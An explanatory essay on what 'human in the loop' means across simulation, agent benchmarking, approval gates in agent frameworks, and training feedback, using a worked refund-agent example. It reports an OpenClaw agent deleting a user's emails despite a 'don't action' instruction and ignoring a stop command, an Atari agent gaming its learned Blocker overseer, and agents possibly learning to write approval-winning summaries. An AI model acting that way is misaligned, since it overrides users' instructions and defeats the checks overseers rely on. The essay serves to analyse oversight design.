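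ACM SIGSIM describes a second use, in which designers study how people perform with a system before building it. They measure the operator as well as the machine. NASA has often done this with air traffic controllers, to find out how much of their work software could take over. In *Automated Air Traffic Control Operations with Weather and Time-Constraints*, Prevot, Homola and colleagues describe a study in which fifteen controllers and supervisors, some of them recently retired, spent four afternoons in early 2010 handling heavy simulated traffic with software that helped them keep the aircraft a safe distance apart.

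Mercer, Homola and colleagues studied a narrower question, with one controller in charge of one block of airspace. They varied the amount of traffic, the length of the session and the controller's tasks. In some sessions the controller helped detect conflicts (aircraft on course to come too close), and in others only had to resolve them. This let the researchers test whether people solve a problem less well when something else has found it.

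In another experiment, air traffic controllers worked through four 30-minute scenarios, directing traffic in some and only monitoring it in others. The researchers recorded eye movements, workload and situation awareness, the grasp of what is happening around you. The controllers' awareness was lower when they only monitored, and it fell further as the workload rose. But they thought it was the same in both roles, so their own reports would not have revealed the difference.

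These studies are also hard to repeat because people differ. Kraut, Mercer and colleagues, in *How do Air Traffic Controllers Use Automation and Tools Differently*, had two controllers use the same software tools to manage identical airspace, where several streams of arriving aircraft converged on a single point. At both a fairly normal workload and a higher one, the two manoeuvred the aircraft in different ways. Once one controller has turned an aircraft that the other left alone, they no longer face the same traffic. Even a single controller can't repeat a session exactly, because they remember the first one. On a brake rig, by contrast, engineers can repeat a stop from the same speed on the same simulated ice as often as they like, with only small variations in the real parts.

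Small groups are common in this field because few people have the necessary skills, so one unusual participant can affect the result considerably. Researchers can reduce this problem by putting each participant through every condition and comparing each person's results across conditions. Claudatos's *The Effect of Automating Routine Tasks on Air Traffic Controller Conflict Detection* used this kind of "repeated measures" analysis on earlier simulation data from eight retired controllers to examine their workload and how well they detected conflicts.

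None of these participants authorised a real action. If a controller clears a simulated aircraft to descend, no real aircraft moves, provided that the simulation is cut off from working systems. The controller may not have much authority over the simulated traffic either. In *A Controller-in-the Loop Simulation of Ground-Based Automated Separation Assurance*, another NASA study, software detected and resolved conflicts and alerted the controller only to the cases it had set aside. The controller monitored the software and handled those cases. The study is called "controller-in-the-loop" because a real controller took part, although the researchers were testing a plan to leave most decisions to software.

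### One abbreviation for both

Engineers often shorten "human in the loop" to HITL, and some also use HITL for "hardware in the loop". NAFEMS, an international association for engineering simulation, lists both uses in a glossary it compiled with the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE). The entries are "Hardware in the Loop (HIL, HWIL, HITL)" and "Human in the Loop (HITL, HuITL)". The first describes a simulation that includes real operational components, and the second describes one with real-time human interaction. Using only HIL and HuITL would prevent the confusion if all engineers did it.

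Both meanings of HITL appear in aviation. Mercer and colleagues use the term for studies with human air traffic controllers. In the documentation for PX4, open-source software that flies drones, the H stands for hardware. PX4's *Hardware in the Loop Simulation (HITL)* describes a mode in which the normal software runs on a real flight controller, the drone's onboard computer, while another computer simulates the flight. The real sensors don't start, and the simulator supplies their data. According to MathWorks' *PX4 Hardware-in-the-Loop System Architecture*, the mode also disables the actuators, so the software can't spin real propellers.

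A person can fly the simulated drone with a joystick, but the drone can also fly a mission by itself. A manufacturer could therefore truthfully report a thousand successful HITL flights in which nobody touched the controls. Someone who knew the abbreviation only from discussions of AI might think a person had approved each manoeuvre. A full set of HITL tests wouldn't show that a person can intervene at all.

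PX4 also has a software-in-the-loop mode, SITL, which runs entirely on a development computer. HITL uses more real equipment, but it isn't more realistic in every respect. According to PX4, SITL executes more of the standard system code, because some modules skip part of their normal work in HITL mode.

### When a language model plays the person

Developers of AI agents have recently adopted a similar test, in which the person may be simulated too. A customer service agent needs a customer to talk to, and human volunteers are slow and expensive, so many developers have a second language model play the customer. τ-bench, a widely used test of this kind, has 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. The simulated customer receives instructions, such as to book a one-way flight from New York to Seattle, and makes the request in conversation. The agent has to follow the company's policies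 and use software tools to look up or change records. A program then compares the final state of the database with the correct one.

When an agent is tested with simulated customers, the agent corresponds to the control unit in a brake test, and the customers correspond to part of the simulated road. Someone might reasonably call the test interactive, but no human takes part. Its value depends on how closely the simulated customers resemble real ones, just as the value of a brake test depends on how accurately the bus is modelled.

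Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, tested this by replacing the simulated customers with people. They had 451 participants play customers in the same 165 tasks, with the same agent, and compared them with 31 language models in the same role. To compare how often a simulator and people did something, such as write politely, they used this score:

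score = 100 × 2 · min(M, H) / (M + H)

M is the rate for the language model and H the rate for humans. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0 percent of its turns and people in 15.3 percent, so the score is 100 × (2 × 15.3) / (49.0 + 15.3), or about 48. Equal rates would score 100. Zhou and colleagues averaged many such scores into four measures of behaviour: style, how much information the customer gives, requests for clarification, and reactions to errors. They then averaged these four with two further measures, which compared the agent's success rate with the simulator to its success rate with people, and the simulator's ratings of the agent to human ratings.

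The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 out of 100. Different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, which is a more realistic target than 100. The simulated customers tended to be wordy and cooperative and to give all their details at once. Real people sent short messages, left things out and sometimes lost patience. The agent completed 63.6 percent of tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose language models, reaching 77.8 percent with the easiest. Four models that other researchers had trained to imitate users or human behaviour produced lower success rates than people did. Zhou and colleagues think this was because those models were bad at following the instructions, not because they were more realistic customers.

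A simulator can behave unlike a person and still predict an agent's performance fairly well. GPT-4o was far too polite, but when Zhou and colleagues grouped the tasks by difficulty, the agent's success rates with GPT-4o differed from its rates with people by about 10 percentage points on average, compared with about 8 between groups of people. The overall index is therefore not a reliable guide to which simulator will best predict an agent's success. It is also not obvious how to make a simulator more human. When the researchers rewrote GPT-5-mini's instructions to reflect what they had learned about people, some of its habits became more realistic, but its overall score on a sample of 50 tasks fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

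The people in the study also judged the conversations differently from the program that marked the results. They rated 70.6 percent of the conversations it marked as failures as successful, and a third of those it marked as successes as failures or only partly successful. Either could be wrong, because the program accepts only one final database state, even if there was another good way to help, and a satisfied customer may not notice that the agent recorded the wrong thing.

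Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that an agent's success rate also depends on which model plays the customer. With GPT-4o as the agent throughout, the success rate on the shop tasks was 67.0 percent when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9 percent when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A developer could therefore seem to have improved an agent by changing only the simulated customer. The researchers also recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to try 18 of the tasks. With the Americans, the agent's success rate was 39.0 percent on tasks where it had been 60 percent with simulated customers, and 30.8 percent on tasks where it had been zero.

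That second difference is probably exaggerated. The researchers chose the hardest tasks because the agent had failed them in all five simulated attempts, but an agent with a one-in-five chance of success on each attempt would fail all five about a third of the time. Some of those tasks would probably have looked easier in a second round with the same simulator. There were also only three tasks at each level of difficulty.

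The results differed between groups of people too. The agent succeeded 50.6 percent of the time with White Americans who spoke Standard American English and 39.4 percent of the time with Black Americans who spoke African American Vernacular English. The simulated customers also predicted its performance less accurately for the second group, with an average error of 20.3 percentage points instead of 11.7. The differences between countries were smaller and not statistically significant. Zhou and colleagues drew their participants from a mostly English-speaking US population, so their 63.6 percent may not apply to customers elsewhere. Both studies asked people to play a role, and a person who has really lost a booking might be less patient. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) also found consistent differences between human and simulated users, so the general finding doesn't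 depend on τ-bench alone.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that developers keep using simulated customers for broad comparisons, since they are fast and make it easy to compare many agents. Developers would then have people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the agents still rank in the same order. This would put real humans in the loop of the test, but as customers. To find out whether its staff would catch a wrong refund before the agent paid it, an airline would have to test the staff.

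## In operations: a person whose decision an action waits for

Suppose an online shop has an AI agent that answers complaints and handles 10,000 refunds in a typical month. It pays 9,400 of them without consulting anyone. The other 600 are for more than $200 each, and a manager must approve those before the agent can pay them. When the shop tells customers that it keeps a human in the loop, it means this manager, even though she may never have labelled a training example or taken part in a simulation.

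In its authority sense, "human in the loop" means a person who must make a decision before an action can take effect in a system handling real cases.

### Gates and switches

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) defines "in the loop" and "on the loop" by cause and effect. A person is in the loop if the decision process cannot produce a decision without that person's contribution. A person is on the loop if the process produces decisions by default, but the person can intervene to prevent, change or override them. Baum and Laux propose these definitions and deliberately did not survey how others use the terms.

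They compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch. Nothing passes a closed gate until someone opens it. On a railway, for example, trains keep running over a switch whether or not anyone is in the signal box, but a signaller can use it to send one down another track. The shop manager's role would become clear if she went home ill. She is a gate if the large refunds would then pile up unpaid, and at most a switch if they would go out as usual.

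An older approach ranks such arrangements by how much the machine does. On a scale published by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens in 2000, the computer at level 5 carries out its suggestion if a human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto the suggestion before carrying it out. The scale treats this as one more step towards automation, but Baum and Laux argue that it changes the person's role in kind, from a gate to a switch. The manager might not notice the difference on an ordinary day, since she reads each request and decides in both cases. But during her holiday, a level 5 system would pay no large refunds, while a level 6 system would pay them all.

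Baum and Laux count a person as in the loop if a payment needs her sign-off, however routine the sign-off has become. If she only watches and the payment would go out anyway, they don't count her as in the loop, because her silence makes no difference to that payment. They still see a use in her watching, since she would stop a bad payment. Stopping one makes her necessary to that outcome, but a person in the loop is necessary to every outcome.

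People on the loop can also act at different times. A supervisor who watches the 9,400 small refunds on a screen and can cancel one before the money leaves is on the loop in real time, or "synchronously". One who reads a weekly summary can only change how the agent treats later customers, which Baum and Laux call asynchronous. Whoever chose the $200 limit and can revise it has what they call anticipatory influence. If the shop holds small refunds overnight so that someone can look through them before the bank transfer, Baum and Laux still class the review as synchronous, because the reviewer can act before the payment takes effect. But if the transfer can't start until the review is finished, the reviewer would seem to be a gate under their rule about sign-offs.

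### Which decision?

Whether a system has a human in the loop also depends on which decision is meant. Baum and Laux give the example of a self-driving car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, so the driver is in the loop for lane changes. The same car chooses its own route around traffic, and the driver can override the choice but doesn't have to do anything, so the driver is on the loop for routing. The car also brakes by itself in an emergency, too fast for anyone to correct it. The driver has no useful role at that moment, but someone who can adjust the sensitivity of the brakes beforehand still has anticipatory influence. One person could have all these roles on a single journey.

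The shop's refunds raise the same difficulty, because as a single process they satisfy neither definition. The manager isn't in the loop, because most refunds go out without her. She isn't on the loop either, because that requires every refund to go out by default, and 600 don't. The definitions work only if the shop separates the refunds that wait for her decision from those that don't. It can then accurately say it has a human in the loop for refunds above $200.

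Even that claim is narrower than it seems, because the manager must approve large refunds but the agent can turn a customer down without anyone's approval. If the agent wrongly decides that a customer with a broken $480 coffee machine deserves nothing, it proposes no payment for the manager to review. The approval step protects the shop's money from the agent's mistakes but doesn't protect customers from wrongful refusals. An insurer that wanted to protect its customers would require a person to approve refusals.

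Even with the limit, most of the money may go out without approval. If the small refunds average $60 and the large ones $400, then $564,000 a month is refunded without approval and $240,000 with it.

### One refund through the gate

A developer can build such a gate with a framework, a ready-made set of software parts for building agents. LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop* documents the gate in one popular framework, which relies on a companion product called LangGraph to pause and resume the agent. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* does the same for the company's Agents SDK, or software development kit. The two gates work in similar ways. If the agent accepts the complaint about the coffee machine, the refund goes through these steps:

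1. **The proposal.** The language model can't move money. It produces a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and the values to use, such as "issue refund, order 7714, $480". Ordinary software around the model carries out the request.
2. **The rule.** Before running the tool, the software checks the call against rules that the developer wrote. In LangChain, the developer lists the tools that need review and can add a condition on the values, here that the amount is above $200. OpenAI's version is a setting called needsApproval, which can apply to every call or depend on a function that examines the values.
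3. **The saved state.** Because 480 is more than 200, the software leaves the tool alone and stores the agent's progress, including the call that is waiting. Under LangChain, an identifier lets the software find the right conversation later. OpenAI's kit can turn the state into text for the shop to keep in a database.
4. **The pause.** The agent stops, and the shop's own application shows the manager the name of the tool and the proposed values. No server needs to keep running in the meantime.
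5. **The decision.** The manager answers, and the application passes her answer to the framework.
6. **The resumption.** The software loads the saved state and continues the same run, with the refund paid or refused.

For a $35 refund, the process ends at the second step because the condition is false. The tool runs at once, and the manager never learns of the refund.

At the fifth step, LangChain lets the developer offer up to four answers. If the manager approves, the tool runs with the values the model proposed. She can also edit the call, perhaps to pay $400 because the customer is keeping the accessories. The agent then receives a note that a reviewer replaced its call on purpose and that it should not repeat the original. If she rejects the call, the tool doesn't run and the agent receives her reason, if she gave one. The fourth answer, "respond", is for tools that only ask a person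 a question, and it passes the reply back as if the tool had succeeded. LangChain warns against using it to refuse something. If the manager typed "No, this customer has had a refund already" as a response, no money would move, but the agent might well tell the customer that the refund had gone through.

OpenAI's guide describes approval and rejection but not editing. The manager could get much the same result by rejecting the $480 with a message to offer $400. The model would then have to propose a new call, which would come back to her because $400 is also above the limit.

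LangChain explains that when a paused step resumes, LangGraph runs the whole step again, including any code before the pause. If the shop's developer wrote a step that emailed the customer about a coming refund and then asked the manager for approval, the customer would get the email once before the manager decided and again afterwards. LangChain advises developers to put actions with outside effects after the pause or in a separate step.

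The rule also runs twice, once before the pause and once on resumption, and this can let an action go ahead after a person has rejected it. Suppose the rule looks up the current limit, and head office raises it from $200 to $500 while the coffee machine refund is waiting. The manager clicks "reject" and has every reason to think she has stopped the payment. But the software checks the rule again, finds that a $480 refund no longer needs review, ignores her answer and pays. LangChain documents this behaviour and tells developers to write rules that always give the same result for the same call.

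OpenAI's kit lets a reviewer authorise several actions with one decision. The reviewer can approve a tool for the rest of a run, and the agent can then use it again without further approval. When an agent operates a computer by moving the pointer and clicking, one approval can cover a series of these actions. Both options save time, but the reviewer authorises some actions without considering each one.

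The framework also doesn't check that a human made the decision, so a developer could use a feature called "human-in-the-loop" to build a system with no human in it. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* says the run pauses so that "a person or policy" can decide, and its short example prints the name of each waiting tool and then approves it automatically. That example is only a demonstration, and one in the longer guide asks someone to type yes or no. But for some tools, OpenAI also supports approval by code as a regular feature, and the run then continues without pausing.

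### When nobody answers

A gate needs some arrangement for when the person doesn't respond. According to LangGraph's documentation, a paused agent waits indefinitely, and Cloudflare, which sells a service for running agents, describes approvals that can take months or years. If the shop's manager is away for a fortnight with no deputy, the customer with the broken coffee machine has to wait until the manager returns.

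The facts can change during a long wait for the manager's approval. The customer might have got the $480 back through their bank, or the shop might have sent a replacement. LangChain therefore advises developers to look up outside information such as prices, stock and policies again before the action runs.

A team that can't wait indefinitely for a person's decision has to set a deadline and decide what happens when it passes. In *Human-in-the-loop AI agent*, an example from Temporal, whose software runs long processes, the agent cancels a risky action if the reviewer rejects it or doesn't answer in time. OpenAI recommends the same for agents that do cybersecurity work, saying the software should "fail closed" if the review times out. In *Resume Interrupts Programmatically*, a question on LangChain's forum, a developer asked how to make an agent continue with a default value if the user hadn't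 replied within a set number of seconds. The developer understood that the surrounding application would have to do this. The agent could then do anything from dropping the task to going ahead with it, depending on how the developer had told it to treat the default value.

The choice affects whether the manager is in the loop at all:

| If the manager doesn't answer | The $480 refund | Her role |
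|---|---|---|
| The software keeps waiting | Stays unpaid and undecided | In the loop |
| The software cancels at the deadline | Ends in a refusal | In the loop for payments, but not for refusals |
| The software pays at the deadline | Goes out | On the loop, with a limited time to veto |

A developer could move the shop from the second row to the third by changing a line or two of code. The manager would see the same screen and buttons, and the shop might still say it had a human in the loop.

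Cancelling is also not safe for everyone. The shop keeps its $480, but the customer loses a refund because somebody was busy. If an insurer's software treated an unanswered claim as refused, it would refuse claims without the check that the claims handler was there to provide. "Fail closed" is good advice when the danger is in acting, as it usually is with an agent that could attack a computer network. When a refusal could do harm, the software should keep the case open or pass it to another person.

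### Telling the model to ask first

A developer could also skip the gate and write in the agent's instructions, "Check with the manager before you pay any refund above $200." This might work just as well on most days, but the model would be able to pay a large refund without asking, so the shop would be relying on it to follow the instruction every time.

An instruction to wait for approval can fail, as Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta's AI laboratory, found in February 2026. She was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that connects to users' own accounts. According to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, she had asked it to suggest which messages to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent had followed this instruction for weeks on a small test inbox, but on her real one it began deleting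 and archiving hundreds of messages. She told it to stop from her phone, but it continued until she ran to the computer and shut down its processes.

Yue says this happened because the real inbox was too big. A language model can take in a limited amount of text at once, and when a conversation exceeds that limit, the software replaces the earlier parts with a shorter summary, a step known as compaction. Her instruction was in the earlier part, and the summary left it out. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* gives the same explanation and notes that an instruction in a separate memory file would have survived compaction. The agent later wrote the rule to such a file. That makes the rule harder to lose, but it is still an instruction, and neither account suggests that the file could block a deletion.

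Yue was never in the loop by Baum and Laux's test, because the agent could delete messages without waiting for her decision, and it did. She had good reason to think she was in the loop, but she was on it, and she could stop the agent only from another room.

With a gate, the software that runs the tools checks each action, so the check doesn't depend on the model's memory of the rule. Anthropic explains in the documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, that instructions shape what the model tries to do, but the program around the model enforces the permission rules, and no instruction changes what that program allows. If the $200 limit were lost from the refund agent's memory halfway through a conversation, the agent might propose a $480 refund without mentioning the manager, but the gate would still stop the proposal.

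However, a gate only covers actions that are routed through it. The University of Vermont points out in its guidance on Claude Code that the agent can reach the same files through its built-in file tools or through commands it runs on the computer, and that a control on one doesn't automatically cover the other. The refund agent might have a second tool that issues store credit with no limit. It might also pay $480 as three refunds of $160, each below the limit, and a rule that checks one call at a time would let all three through. This could happen without any attempt at evasion, for example if a customer asked for separate refunds on three parts of an order.

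Lecture slides from UT Austin separate what an agent can access from when it must ask for approval. Some actions are better handled by limiting access. If the shop never wants its agent to pay a refund above $2,000, the simplest way is to give the agent a payment account that can't pay more than that. No manager then has to review larger refunds, so a tired one can't approve them by mistake.

### Stopping one particular action

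The strongest argument for the authority sense is that it describes an arrangement in which someone can stop a particular action. Suppose the claim about the coffee machine is fraudulent and the photograph of the damage comes from another customer's complaint. Once the agent has accepted the claim, the people who trained and tested the model can't prevent the payment. The manager can stop it with one click, without knowing why the model made the error or waiting for an improved version.

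Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, describe review without this power. For three months, eight tutors at a German university read conversations between students and an AI learning assistant, each giving feedback on at least five a week. The conversations were already over, so a tutor could not take back an answer that had misled a student. In Baum and Laux's terms, the tutors were asynchronously on the loop. The lecturer wanted to assess the quality of the feedback before using it, and the researchers updated the assistant only once. One of the tutors' main complaints was that they couldn't see what effect their work had. With eight participants in one course, the study is too small to show how common this complaint is, but the tutors had reason to make it, since no answer waited for their review.

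Someone on the loop in real time can also stop a particular action, but they have to notice the bad refund and act before the money leaves. The shop's agent pays about 14 refunds an hour, day and night, so a watcher who steps out for ten minutes will miss two or three, and any mistakes among them will go through. If the manager steps out, the large refunds wait until she returns, provided the gate holds them when she doesn't respond.

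The gate doesn't ensure that she thinks about what she approves. Baum and Laux's definition requires her contribution to be necessary, and her click is necessary whether or not she has read anything. In their view, someone who must approve every decision but does so without real judgement is in the loop but isn't overseeing anything. They also use this distinction to interpret European law. Faas and colleagues, who include Baum, likewise write that routine approval at a gate provides no oversight. A manager who approves everything passes on each proposed action unchanged, so she resembles the human amplifier that Birmingham and Taylor wanted in 1954, but with no amplification.

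The manager may have little to go on even if she wants to decide carefully. LangChain's standard request gives her the tool, the values and a description, which by default only repeats the tool and the values. "Issue refund, order 7714, $480" leaves out the photograph and the fact that it also appeared in another complaint. The developer can add more, but if the addition is the agent's own summary of the case, she has to rely on the agent's account to judge its work. Baum and Laux treat this as a separate matter from whether she is in the loop. A person can form a view independently of the system or through it, and her value as a check often depends on which she does. They cite research by Green and Chen, who found that algorithmic risk scores can change people's decisions and sometimes make them worse or less fair, even when the decision formally belongs to the person.

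If the manager spends two minutes on each of the 600 large refunds, they take her 20 hours a month. Reviewing all 10,000 at that pace would take 333 hours, or about two full-time jobs, which is why the shop has a limit. If she spends ten seconds on each, the 600 take an hour and 40 minutes. In both cases, the shop could record 600 refunds and 600 human decisions.

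## The broad reading, and whether training or testing can stand in for authority

In its broad sense, "human in the loop" covers any person involved with an automated system, including the insurer's clerks, the air traffic controllers in NASA's simulations and the online shop's manager. Stryker writes in *What is human-in-the-loop?*, an explainer for IBM, that in AI the phrase means human involvement "at some point in the AI workflow". *What is Human-in-the-Loop?*, a glossary entry from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), applies it to systems that include "human feedback or intervention as part of their operation". The people may guide the system, correct its errors or make the final decision.

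*Human In The Loop*, from the engineering association IEEE, uses one definition for machine learning, control systems, simulation and decision support. In each, a person inside an automated process supplies judgement, validation or correction that the system can't reliably produce by itself. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* extends the loop to a system's whole life. The people it lists include those who define requirements, train models and give feedback, as well as "ultimate authorities with override capabilities". Someone could spend a career defining requirements without ever having the authority to override a system.

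The broad definitions differ on whether someone who only monitors a system is in the loop. IEEE describes a person who monitors an autonomous system and steps in only when something goes wrong as on the loop, not in it. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* combines the two categories as "human-in/on-the-loop". A supervisor who watches the shop's small refunds on a screen would therefore count under the HCAI definition but not under IEEE's.

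Wilson and colleagues quote a similar definition, which asks for human input "at some level", and call it so vague as to be practically meaningless. It is hard to think of a system that would fail it, because somebody labelled the examples, chose the data or wrote the rules for every AI product on sale. A company that claims a human in the loop in this sense has hardly distinguished its product from any other.

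The broad sense still has some merit. Whoever set the shop's $200 limit affects 9,400 refunds a month that the manager never sees, and a company deciding where it needs people should consider that role as well as hers. A stronger argument is that one act can serve several purposes. If a reviewer's decision stops a bad payment and also teaches the model, separate terms may divide a single job.

### A correction that is also a label

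Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells a service that can combine the two. AWS's *Using Amazon Augmented AI for Human Review* describes how people review a model's low-confidence predictions, such as those for a scanned mortgage application with poor handwriting. Developers set the confidence threshold and, according to AWS, can adjust it at any time to balance accuracy against cost. AWS's *Amazon Augmented AI* lists insurance claims among the uses and says customers can retrain their models to improve them over time.

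Suppose the insurer sets the threshold at 90 percent, and its software reads a repair estimate as $1,300 with 62 percent confidence. The software sends the form to a clerk, who sees that the first digit is a seven and types $7,300. The claim goes ahead with the right figure, and the scan and her answer become a training example. She has acted in both the authority sense and the training sense with one correction. AWS likewise suggests that transcription customers build a custom vocabulary from reviewers' corrections so that the software does better on similar recordings.

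But the clerk's review can serve one purpose without the other. If the insurer's software pays $1,300 at once and sends her the form afterwards, her answer is just as good a label, but it comes too late to prevent the underpayment. If the software waits for her but the engineers never retrain it, she protects this customer, but the software will misread the next badly written seven. She does the same work either way, so someone who wanted to know which arrangement the insurer has would need to ask what happens to the claim while she reads it and what happens to her answer later.

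*Automating Document Intelligence in Statutory City Planning* (2026) defines "human in the loop" as an arrangement of this kind, where the AI works autonomously and passes exceptions and low-confidence cases to a person. This definition is much narrower than the broad sense, but it shares a weakness with uncertainty sampling, because no clerk sees the forms that the software misreads with high confidence. In the paper's own system, the city planner remains the main actor and the AI assists.

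AWS also lets developers send a random sample for review, which can include mistakes the model made with high confidence. If 1 percent of the shop's 10,000 monthly refunds were wrong and it reviewed a random 5 percent, the sample of 500 would contain about five of the 100 wrong refunds. The shop could roughly estimate its error rate, but about 95 wrong refunds would go unreviewed.

### Approvals as training data

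Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, also define the phrase broadly, to include people who give feedback, validate output, make decisions or label data. They trace it to three lineages: aviation, where the human in the loop has to prevent unintended harm; autonomous weapons, where the human authorises consequential actions; and machine learning, where the human's interactions help to train the model. Their list of lineages is shorter than Anderson and Fort's and does not include simulation.

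According to Mitchell and colleagues, the three lineages now meet in the user of an AI agent. The user asks for a task, watches for trouble and approves the agent's steps, and the developer may use those approvals to train the next version. For instance, when the shop's manager approves a refund proposed by the agent, the money is paid out and the log records a success. If the developer trains on that log, the agent becomes more likely to propose similar refunds.

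The combination works well if the manager's decisions are good. But suppose 20 of the 600 large refunds are wrong and she catches only five. The shop pays the other 15, and the training program then takes them from the log as examples of good work, so the agent learns to repeat the mistakes she missed.

Mitchell and colleagues worry that this could reinforce itself. A tired reviewer may approve any explanation that reads fluently. If training treats approval as success, the agent may learn to produce confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim, even if no developer intends it. Careful review would then become even less likely.

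They present this as a risk and don't document a deployed agent that developed this way. Their evidence is indirect and includes research in which people preferred models that validated them. But the risk is plausible enough to affect how a company uses its approvals. They suggest planting known errors among an agent's outputs to see whether the reviewer catches them. If the manager caught only three out of ten, the shop would have good reason to keep her approvals out of the training data and to doubt that its gate was stopping many errors.

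### A person who trained a replacement

An experiment in *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) combined the purposes even more closely. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error, so it usually has to do something harmful before it can learn not to. The researchers wanted an agent to learn without causing a single catastrophe. They used three Atari games and chose what counted as a catastrophe in each: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the player's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner.

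At each step, a person saw the state of the game and the action that the agent proposed. The action went ahead unless it was catastrophic, in which case the person substituted a safe one and the agent received a penalty. The software saved each state and proposed action, along with whether the person had blocked the action. After four to four and a half hours, the researchers used these records to train a second program, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions. The person then stopped watching, and the Blocker oversaw the agent for another 12 to 24 hours.

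Every time the person blocked an action, they exercised authority over it and also supplied a label. Since the whole thing took place in a video game, they were arguably a human in the loop in the simulation sense too. This is about as good a case for the broad reading as anyone could ask for, because the three narrower senses would describe the same keypress three times. (Strictly, the person was on the loop by Baum and Laux's definitions, since an action went ahead unless the person blocked it.)

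In Pong and Space Invaders, the agents caused no catastrophes, while agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 per game. In Road Runner, the death rate fell from one in 200 frames to one in 10,000.

Saunders and colleagues also tested whether training could replace blocking. They gave other agents heavy penalties for catastrophic actions but let them take those actions. These agents learned to avoid most catastrophes but never stopped causing some. In Pong, the researchers found that the agent kept forgetting to avoid the catastrophic action and had to repeat it to learn again. Even the agent with a Blocker attempted a catastrophic move about once in every 100 games after mastering Pong, and the Blocker stopped it each time.

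The agent forgot because it was still learning. When the researchers turned learning off, the attempts became rarer, and when they also made the agent always choose its top-rated action, the attempts stopped. A company that freezes its model before release might therefore avoid this particular problem. But for an agent that continued to learn, penalties alone weren't enough, and each action had to be checked. A program that had learned from a person did the checking, without needing a person to be present.

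An early version of the Blocker failed in Road Runner, where the agent could earn more points by dying at the right moment and replaying part of the first level than by playing the second. The Blocker had learned to prevent the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to run along the top of the screen to the corner and wait for the Coyote to kill it there. The Blocker apparently didn't classify this as a catastrophe, and the death rate rose almost to the level of an agent with no oversight. The person who had been overseeing the agent would probably have recognised the problem at once, but was no longer watching. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes among the 20,000 labelled frames and retrained the Blocker, which reduced deaths by a factor of 20 but didn't eliminate them.

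They couldn't simply have kept the person there, because of the cost. They estimated the time a person must spend as

C = t · ρ · N

where t is the time it takes to judge one observation, N is the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs to learn from, and ρ is the number of observations for each catastrophe among them. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, so C was about 15,900 seconds, or 4.4 hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, ρ rose to around 100,000. If it had been that high from the start, collecting 120 examples would have taken about 110 days. The better an agent behaves, the longer a person has to watch it to see the mistakes that the Blocker must learn to catch.

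Researchers continued to combine intervention with training. *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (2018) describes a supervisor who overrides unsafe actions and whose interventions also provide data that can update the system's behaviour. *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (2025) applies learning from interventions to mobile robots. If the supervisor remains after training, they can continue both to override unsafe actions and to provide data for updates. In the Atari experiment, the person's authority ended when the Blocker took over. After that, the person, like a labeller, could not stop the Road Runner agent.

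### Four questions about each sense

So one act can serve several purposes, but a person who serves one purpose doesn't necessarily serve the others. People can easily assume otherwise without noticing. Stryker's explainer, for example, says that people can approve, pause or override a system's outputs, and cites European law on human oversight. Its section on how this works then lists supervised learning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and active learning, which are all ways to train a model. A company could use all three and still have nobody who could pause or override the system's outputs.

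Wilson and colleagues advise anyone who encounters the phrase to ask first whether it refers to learning or to decision-making. Four more specific questions separate all three of the narrower senses:

| | Training sense | Simulation sense | Authority sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which loop closes? | Feedback changes the model, which produces new outputs | The operator's response changes the simulated world | The action changes the real world, which may supply the next input |
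| When does the person act? | Before release, or between versions | During an exercise or test | At runtime, before the action takes effect |
| What happens if they do nothing? | The model learns less, and any released version carries on as before | The simulated situation develops without them, or the test stops | The action waits |
| What can they still change? | What later versions tend to do | Their own skill, or the designers' plans | This particular action |

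The third question is often the most useful, because it doesn't depend on how busy or important the person seems. The insurer's software would continue to refuse claims if all the clerks stopped labelling, but no refusals would go out if the claims handlers who must agree to each one stopped work. When the phrase is used in the broad sense, none of the four questions can be answered until someone says what the person does.

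People can control a system without being present, as the owner of a thermostat does by setting it to 20 degrees and going out. The shop's engineers control the agent in this way, because they can retrain it, change its limits or withdraw it, and can find out whether the change worked. A clerk who labelled a few thousand claims two years ago helped train the agent, but has no access to the software and so doesn't have this kind of control.

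Baum and Laux make a similar distinction. They count setting a limit in advance as anticipatory influence only if the person can inspect the results and revise the limit while the system is in use. If nobody can revisit a choice, they class it as design. By this standard, a company has some control over a model through the people who can retrain it, but it can't claim that control just because it once paid people to label data.

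### One hundred wrong refunds

If 1 percent of the shop's 10,000 monthly refunds are wrong, it pays out 100 wrong refunds a month when nobody intervenes. Suppose 20 of them are above $200. The manager sees only refunds above that amount, so she can stop at most those 20, and fewer if she misses any.

Now suppose the shop retrains the agent on feedback about its past decisions, which halves the error rate. The retraining prevents about 50 wrong refunds a month, far more than the manager can. But it can't stop any particular wrong refund, and nobody could list the 50 it prevented, because those mistakes never happened.

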